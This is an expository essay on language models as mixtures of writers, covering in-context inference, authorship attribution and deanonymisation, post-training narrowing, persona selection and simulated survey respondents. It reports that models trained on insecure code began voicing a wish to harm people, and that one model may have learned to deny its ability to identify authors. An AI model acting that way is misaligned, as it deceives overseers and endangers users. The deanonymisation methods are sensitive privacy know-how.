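Several theorems treat a few-shot prompt as evidence about the task, much as it can be evidence about the writer. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". To predict the next sentence during training, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues argue that it does the same with the examples in the prompt, inferring the hidden concept they share and continuing with "Polish".

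They prove that as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Each training document comes from one concept, which is a hidden Markov model (a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each).
- The language model has learned the training distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data.
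- The examples distinguish this concept from every other by more than the confusion that comes from joining unrelated examples together.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts that were not in the training data.

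Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, removed two of the restrictions with a result that holds for a finite number of examples and for a model that has learned its training distribution imperfectly. They assume that every task has a minimum probability in the training data and that the tasks differ enough from one another. Under these assumptions, the competing tasks lose weight exponentially as examples accumulate. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the minimum probability, so if a task is a thousand times rarer, the prompt must supply only about ten more bits. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it.

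If we treat each writer as a task, this result implies that a prompt needs only a moderate amount of evidence to identify even a very rare writer, provided that she is in the mixture at all. Two sisters who write almost alike would be hard to tell apart, but confusing them would do little harm. Xie and colleagues show something similar for concepts that a prompt can't distinguish, because such concepts lead to similar outputs.

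The theorems concern only the most likely answer, so they help less with reproducing a person's distribution. The mixture over A, B and C gives "the food" a probability of 0.37, so "anything else" is more likely. "Anything else" is also more likely for B, so the mixture matches her most likely outcome without identifying her. The most likely answer is usually all the user wants for a translation or a nationality, but for B's views on her town it leaves out the one time in ten when she would praise the food.

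Real models also may not follow Bayes' rule closely. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that small transformers can match the exact Bayesian answer in controlled tasks, but that Xie and colagues' theorem doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested large language models in a range of scenarios and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from a prompt. We should therefore treat the bits in this section as what an ideal reader could learn from a prompt. A real model may make poorer use of the same prompt.

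### Naming the author of a passage

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single passage and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

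Success depended heavily on how much the person had written in public.

| Text and author | Share Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit comment, author inactive in that forum over the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comment, author with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit comment, author with over 500 posts there | 69% |
| Story, author without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Story, author with over 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

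Desai and colleagues also gave the models people's names or usernames and asked how familiar each one was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. It also did better on longer texts, as we would expect if evidence accumulates token by token. It named the writer for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

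Much of the evidence for who wrote a text is in its topic. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on each problem. It named one of the authors for 53% of the papers. When it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, the figure was 76%. Commenters on *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a similar impression of an earlier model. One had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from the topic more than the style.

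Models can also infer traits and use them to find someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had revealed about themselves, including inferred facts about their careers, interests and demographics. After removing names and links, they passed each summary to a model that could search the web. It identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. All 338 users had linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile, and Lermen and colleagues say this group was much easier to find than most pseudonymous users. The result shows that a few biographical facts can supply much of the 33 bits needed to single out one person, without clues from style.

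A model's answers about an author are only a rough guide to the weight it gives that author when it continues a text. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so its stated confidence was clearly too low. Post-training can also change the answers. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had often recognised its writer, but the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly. Commenters disagreed about whether the model had lost the ability or had only learned to deny having it.

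### Recognising a writer without being able to imitate her

A single detail can identify someone. If B signs her messages with a phrase that only one person in a million uses, the phrase provides about 20 bits of information about who she is, but it doesn't show what she thinks of her town. To write as her, a model needs roughly the right probabilities for everything she might say.

The same thing can happen without any giveaway. Suppose that predicting B's text takes 0.05 extra bits per token with the model's version of her, and 0.15 with its version of everybody else. The difference, 0.1 bit per token, is evidence that B is the writer. At this rate, the probability the model assigns to B reaches one half after 330 tokens and is close to 1 soon afterwards. But its version of her is still wrong by 0.05 bits per token, and this error remains however much the model writes.

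Desai and colleagues tested this with 565 Reddit accounts. They gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed Opus 5.5 each comment and asked who wrote it. For 166 of the accounts, the model had reported familiarity with the user and had identified them from real comments. It named the user for at least one imitation in 74 of these cases (45%). Among 149 accounts that met neither condition, it named none.

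Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that models can impersonate people they recognise, and 45% is high enough to worry about. But the test was generous, since the model needed only one success in two attempts and the same model judged the imitations. An imitation that exaggerated someone's favourite topic might well have passed. Even so, the model failed with more than half of the people it could recognise.

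Famous writers are now often easy to identify. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, and a prompt can also just name her. Any remaining difference between the model's continuation and what she would write must come mostly from the model's errors about how she writes and from variation in her own writing.

Piper also tried the experiment on friends with almost no public writing, and Claude couldn't name them. For one friend's messages, it guessed Piper herself and another member of the same chat group. The text did contain evidence about its author, but that evidence pointed to the nearest writers the model knew. We would expect this when the right person is missing from the mixture, as with the concepts that Xie and colleagues left out of training.

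A prompt could give the full name, address and date of birth of a grandmother who wrote only on paper. Those details would supply more than 33 bits of information, enough to single out one person on Earth, but the model couldn't work out from them how she wrote.

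## How does training a model as an assistant change the distribution?

Reynolds and McDonell were writing about GPT-3, a base model. If a user types "The best thing about living here is" into a chatbot today, it will probably ask where the user lives or offer a few endings to choose from. Post-training has moved most of the probability to replies like these and away from continuations that a skier or a surfer might write.

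### Examples and ratings

The first stage of post-training trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model still learns to match the split among the writers of its training text. But there are far fewer of these writers, they all write as a helpful assistant, and many are language models. For one version of the open model Olmo 3, this stage used about 2.3 million examples, and two other models wrote all the responses.

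Developers next use the ranked pairs of responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

After RLHF, an answer's probability no longer matches the share of people who would give it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, and each answer's score is the share of raters who prefer it. A model that gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time has an average score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives the first answer scores 0.60. Matching the split was the best strategy for predicting text, but under this scoring the model does better if it never gives the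 answer the minority prefers.

Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty, which is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. The best distribution is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives "the food" a probability of 0.37, "the people" 0.33 and "the quiet" 0.30. If raters score "the people" just 0.2 points above the other two and β is 0.1, its probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 before rescaling. It rises to 0.78, while "the food" falls to 0.12 and "the quiet" to 0.10.

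The distribution can narrow even when no answer is better than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, they found that the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. Some of this may not be bias, since familiar wording can be easier to follow. If the score includes α times the logarithm of the base model's probability, the formula raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β. With a power of 5, chosen for illustration, the three answers end up at 0.52, 0.29 and 0.18. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would give the same probabilities.

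This training also gives the model a recognisable voice, because nearly all the examples and ratings are of one character's replies. Some developers deliberately shape that character's manner, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this work as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so outsiders know little about how the leading companies do it.

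### The same model before and after

Forum users noticed the narrowing before there were controlled comparisons. In 2022, Janus, who wrote "Simulators", called it "mode collapse". The mode is a distribution's most likely value.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, with versions that had gone through four kinds of post-training. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were much more evenly spread. By the usual statistical measure, the post-trained models were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform.

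When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four post-trained 70-billion-weight models chose the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, largely by avoiding repeats. Their lists most often contained no repeated number, which happens in only about one in 650 random lists.

The result was clearer in games. The models played rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

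| Game and model size | Base model | Four post-trained versions | Perfectly random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8 billion | −21.6 | −40.1 to −25.4 | 0 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −50.1 to −21.3 | 0 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8 billion | 33.8 | −55.2 to −13.0 | 71.4 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | −38.0 to 6.2 | 71.4 |

The base model did best in every comparison, but the tests measure randomness rather than how closely a model resembles people. People also pick 7 too often and avoid repeats, so a perfect mixture over human writers would fail some of these tests. The results show that post-training makes a model more predictable, but not how far it moves the model from human answers.

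West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, in which people judged pairs of poems. The base model's poems won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four contests are very few, but we would expect these results if training on people's preferences trades originality for pleasantness.

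In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training to find out when the variety disappears. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart those lists were. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

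| Version | Example responses | Preferred and rejected pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned from the two other models' responses, so ratings hardly contributed to the loss. The Instruct version's examples came from more sources and it lost less at that stage, but the two are hard to compare because Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model. The reinforcement learning here mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so it isn't a test of RLHF.

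Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the loss shrank to less than 10% of its original size on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but got 50–61% of grade-school maths problems right, compared with 93% for Think.

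For stories, the base model's 16 attempts had about as much variety as seven completely different stories, while the post-trained models' attempts had less variety than three. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The post-trained stories also used a more varied vocabulary, so a reader who looked only at word choice could easily miss that the stories had become more alike.

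Models from different companies also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

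Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison. In the same data, they found that responses expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 if they answered the same prompt, and 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. They agree that the answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so the concentration may be a sign of narrowing or may accurately reflect what people write.

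Post-training also affects calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

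The post-trained models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) were significantly worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat format, so the format isn't the cause. Information about confidence may still survive inside the network, however. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of activity in base models that tracks confidence, and adding it to the post-trained versions still changed their stated confidence.

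### One character among many

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model holds that post-training picks out and refines one of a base model's characters. They treat each training example, a request paired with a reply, as evidence about who the assistant is. Training on the example makes the assistant more like a character who would reply that way.

This explains some odd results. Researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and the models also began to write that they wanted to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, because supplying what someone asked for is no evidence of malice. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, wrote that the United States has 38 states, which was true in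 the late 1870s and most of the 1880s.

Activity inside the networks also provides evidence. Certain patterns appear when a model reads text by sarcastic or flattering people, and when researchers strengthen those patterns, the assistant becomes sarcastic or flattering too. One pattern that separates the assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

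They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and set out several views:

- On the "operating system" view, the network is still a neutral simulator of the kind Janus described.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim.
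- A further character may be playing the assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, or the model may be following the plot of a story in which the assistant appears.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Much of the original distribution therefore seems to survive outside a conversation.

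The other observation comes from a coin-toss test. In one prompt, a user promises to give the assistant a probability problem if a coin lands heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences affected the continuation even though it was part of the user's turn, which is hard to explain if post-training changes only how the assistant speaks. This also suggests that those preferences could affect the words a model writes for a target person.

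### What happens to the advice to constrain

For ordinary tasks, post-training achieves much of what Reynolds and McDonell wanted prompts to achieve. A plain request for a translation now usually produces one, so users seldom need special labels to keep the model from writing a row of underscores instead.

Post-training changes the problem of reproducing B, the target person in the earlier example. The base model spread its probability over too many possible writers. Suppose post-training gives the assistant 99% of the weight and leaves the other writers to share the rest in their old proportions. B's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.003, and the evidence a prompt must contain to give her even odds rises from 1.2 bits to 8.4. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 bits per token, that takes 84 tokens instead of 12. If post-training did nothing else, a slightly longer prompt would solve the problem.

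But a prompt such as "Answer as B" may produce the assistant's impression of B, with the assistant's tidy paragraphs and even tone. In terms of the earlier bound, post-training can increase the model's error about B as well as reduce her weight. Identifying her more clearly helps only with the weight, so her answer may still be too close to the assistant's own.

Ruling out a stock answer in the prompt can help, depending on how the distribution has narrowed. Suppose a prompt successfully excludes "the people". In the example where raters favoured that answer, "the food" and "the quiet" go from 0.12 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45, the same ratio as in the base model. In the example where raters favoured familiar text in general, they go to 0.74 and 0.26, so the remaining answers are still tilted towards the familiar.

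### Getting the variety back

In the second example, a temperature of 5 would undo the fifth power and restore the original distribution exactly. But real software applies the temperature to each token instead of to whole answers, so a high temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every step. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one and so allows a higher temperature. At a temperature of 2, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety from it.

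Changing the prompt does more. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that asking for a joke about coffee five times could bring the same joke five times (the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged"). Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five responses with their probabilities in a single reply. A list of five identical jokes would be an unlikely list, so the model has to vary them. The full text of *Verbalized Sampling* reports these results, averaged over several models:

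| Prompt | Variety of jokes (0–100) | Variety of poems (0–100) | Divergence of dice rolls from a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 30.0 | 11.4 | 0.926 |
| A list of five | 58.8 | 18.3 | 0.058 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 62.5 | 21.9 | 0.027 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they needn't match the ones it uses to pick tokens.

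Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues' method still leaves about a third of the variety missing.

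More varied wording doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety in the responses. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. Developers can also train for variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for instance, adds special tokens that call up different kinds of answer, but users can't add these to a finished model.

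Extra variety can improve simulations of a crowd. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to charity, and compared the amounts they gave with those in real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of humans. This matters to researchers who use models as digital twins or as stand-ins for demographic groups, where too little spread is a common complaint.

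Restoring variety helps much less when someone wants B's answer. If a method restored all of the base model's variety, "the quiet" would return to its probability of 0.30, but "the food" and "the people" would also return to theirs, and the user would still need some way to tell the model which answer was hers.

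## Can a short description make a model answer like the members of a group?

A persona prompt asks the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio. This is easier than reproducing one particular person. The description should move weight in the mixture over writers towards those who fit it. Very roughly 20,000 Americans fit the example description, so even a perfect model would have to average over all of them.

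*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) spells out the usual assumption behind surveys of simulated people, which is that each answer is like that of someone picked at random from everyone who matches the description. If that is right, many answers together should look like a survey of the group, and simulated people should be no easier to predict from their descriptions than real people are.

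### Averages, spreads and members

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test that many later researchers have copied. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of thousands of Americans. They gave a model each question with lettered options, recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They then compared them with the shares of survey respondents who chose each option. To specify a group, they described it before the question, using an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

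They used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5.

| Model's answers | Average (group's is 3) | Distance from the group | Agreement with a random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
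| 1 or 5, equally often | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Always 5 | 5 | 2 | 50% |

A model that always answers 3 matches the group's average but no member's answer. The model in the middle row matches the group's distribution of answers perfectly, but it agrees with a given member only half the time. If the description gives no more information about the members, no model can do better.

### Simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 short first-person biographies of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each biography listed traits such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and ended with words like "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers counted the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave a higher probability as its answer. That answer matched the participant's reported vote 85% of the time for the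 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

Argyle and colleagues called the method silicon sampling. The biographies come from a representative survey, so each kind of person appears as often as in the population, regardless of how much they write. The method works only if the model can also accurately predict how each kind of person votes.

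For many participants, the vote was easy to predict from the biography. GPT-3 correctly predicted the votes of 97% of strong partisans, who usually vote for their own party. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was right only 53% to 62% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues say their results don't imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

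Santurkar and colleagues found a smaller benefit on a wider range of questions. They tested nine models on 500 contentious questions, with prompts for 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but usually by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were still represented less well than the others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. When prompted to answer as a Democrat, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. That is the most common view among Democrats, but the model's answers left out those who disagreed.

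Political scientists returned to the election surveys in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They described 7,530 real participants to the model, generated 30 simulated people from each description, and asked the simulated people to rate how warmly they felt towards various groups from 0 to 100. The simulated averages all fell within one standard deviation of the real ones, which is a loose test. The model reproduced the relationships between traits and feelings much less accurately. When the researchers estimated how each trait affected each rating, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of the estimates that differed had the opposite sign.

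The simulated people were also too alike, which would mislead anyone planning a real survey. The simulated data implied that surveying 33 people would almost certainly be enough to detect a change in hostility between the parties, while the real data implied that it would take about ten times as many. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results in July than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

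### How much a description can explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how well people's traits predict their answers. They used regression to predict individual judgements from recorded traits in ten datasets, covering questions such as how toxic a tweet is or whether a comment is ironic. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For the 2012 presidential vote, traits that included political attitudes explained 72%, so Argyle and colleagues had chosen an unusually predictable question.

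To see what 10% means, suppose equal numbers of city and country people rate a politician from 0 to 100. City people give 60 on average and country people 40, with a standard deviation of 30 in each group. The variance within each group is 30² = 900. Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50, which adds 10² = 100. The total variance is 1,000, and where people live explains 100 of it, or 10%.

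A perfect model given only where someone lives can at best predict 60 or 40. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √900 = 30 points. Predicting 50 for everyone gives a typical error of √1,000 ≈ 31.6 points. Knowing the groups perfectly therefore reduces the typical error for individuals by only 5%.

These best guesses also have far too little spread, since every city person gets a 60. Their variance is 100, a tenth of the real figure. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) states the general rule as

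Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y),

where Y is a person's answer, X is the description and E[Y | X] is the average answer of people who fit it. The two sides are equal only if the description completely determines the answer.

To reproduce the spread of the group's answers, the model has to draw at random from their distribution. But then its answer and the person's vary independently, and the typical error rises to √(900 + 900) ≈ 42 points. So the answers that best reproduce a group are worse guesses about its members than the group's average is, and researchers have to choose between reproducing the group and predicting individuals.

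Hu and Collier's regression ignores combinations of traits (churchgoing might matter more among the young, for instance), so the same traits might predict somewhat more than their percentages suggest. They call the regression a weak baseline, but none of the models they tested beat it. Over a set of election-survey questions, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that the regression explained, which is impressive because, unlike the regression, it hadn't seen any of the answers. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing.

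Personal traits predict people's answers poorly in Europe too. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), age, gender, education, income and left-right position together had a correlation of 0.21 with people's answers to the median question, which means they explained about 4% of the variance. The model's answers had an average correlation of 0.027 with the real ones. If the model draws its answers at random, a fairer benchmark is 0.21² ≈ 0.04, the expected correlation between the answers of two random people with the same traits. But the model also failed on the question where the traits were most informative, which was how well people felt they were managing on their household income. The traits had a correlation of 0.47 with the real answers, while the model's answers had one of −0.15, so they tended slightly in the wrong direction.

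### Speaking about a group and speaking as a member

Naming a group in a prompt can also lead a model to imitate people outside the group. Text containing the words "a blind person" is often written by someone sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that a model given such a label will therefore tend to write what outsiders imagine the group would say.

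The researchers tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four post-trained models, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers the models' answers were closer to. When the question was what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models' answers as a white person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

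For many other groups, and for narrower tasks such as rating how toxic a message is, they found little or no such effect. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often made the answers more like those of actual Black men. This makes sense if the name is more common than the label in text by members of the group.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from real members of the group. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its opinions still varied less than people's. The researchers attribute the narrow range to the training loss, which they say favours likely text. But a model minimises that loss by matching how opinions are split among writers, so post-training is a more likely cause.

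Later models still give answers that vary too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to World Values Survey questions had only about 24% of the variance of human answers, and their averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations.

### Larger benchmarks

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets from more than 130 countries and tested 45 models on them. A model scores 100 if it predicts the human distribution exactly and 0 if it does only as well as giving every option the same probability. For example, if 70% of people choose one of two options, a prediction of 58% for that option scores 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

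These models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models scored higher, and among eight models the scores correlated strongly with performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so current models would probably do better. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

The five models tested for this scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when they had to predict a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were but only about 1 for men and women. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on ordinary questions should be smaller.

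Results also depend on what we ask the model to do. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared having a model answer many times as, say, a Democrat with asking it once what percentage of Democrats would choose each option. They used 59 questions on economics and three base models with their post-trained versions. When the models answered in character, the base models were closer to the real distribution in every comparison. The base models understated the differences between groups by about 30%, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. When asked for percentages, the post-trained models were generally better. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only this way, put about 14% of the answers under the wrong options, compared with 27% for a uniform guess.

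A post-trained model can therefore accurately report how opinion divides within a group and still fail to reproduce that division when it answers as one member at a time. For someone who only wants the percentages, asking for them directly works better.

Training on survey results helps more than rewording the prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the loss, so the model had to match each group's whole distribution of answers instead of its most common answer. On questions about new topics, Llama 3 70B's average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers was 0.138 with the best of their prompts and 0.094 after training. A uniform guess scored 0.178, and two samples of real people from the same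 group differed by 0.031. Training therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt's distance and the distance between human samples.

The improvement carried over to a survey by a different organisation and, for the smaller model tested, to age groups that weren't in the training data. Before training, naming an education level in the prompt barely moved that model's answers towards those of people with that education, but after training it did. This suggests that a short description can work much better once a model has been trained to use it.

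### More description, different answers

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares the answers produced by increasingly detailed prompts with those from a Korean survey. The table gives the percentage who chose the first of two options.

| Question | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Demographics | Full persona | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment as a priority | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
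| Means of protecting it | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |

The average error over the five questions was 45 points with no persona, 42 for a Korean citizen, 25 with demographics and 28 with the full persona. Demographics reduced the error a lot here, but the further details raised it slightly overall. On climate technology, those details moved the answer by 64 points, past the human figure. A prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people it describes.

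Other recent tests of added description also had mixed results. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found no consistent gain from persona prompts in the two small models it tested. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas based on unrelated public data rarely did better than basic demographics.

Even if a model gets the totals right for every question, its simulated people may not resemble any real person in their combination of answers. If 60% of people in a survey support a carbon tax and 60% support nuclear power, a model could match both figures but produce far too many people who support both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real person's complete set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. In their main tests,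 all six models did worse than a program that used the human totals to pick each answer separately, ignoring connections between questions.

A copula, a standard statistical model that reproduces both the totals for each question and the connections between answers, did better than every language model in that study. It also beat all 37 language models, including GPT-5.5, in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). But a copula has to be fitted to real answers to the same questions, and people simulate surveys mainly to avoid collecting those answers.

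### When group estimates are useful

The case for simulating groups is that errors about individuals can cancel out. If a model's guesses about people are each off by 30 points in random directions, the average over 900 people is off by only about one point. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. If a model makes every Democrat 10 points too hostile to Republicans, the average over a million simulated Democrats will still be 10 points too hostile.

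Comparisons between two averages are safer, because an error that affects both equally drops out. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes a project in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects of 476 survey-experiment treatments, such as reading a text about vaccines. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects and were about as accurate as those of human experts. The predictions were just as good for studies published after GPT-4's training.

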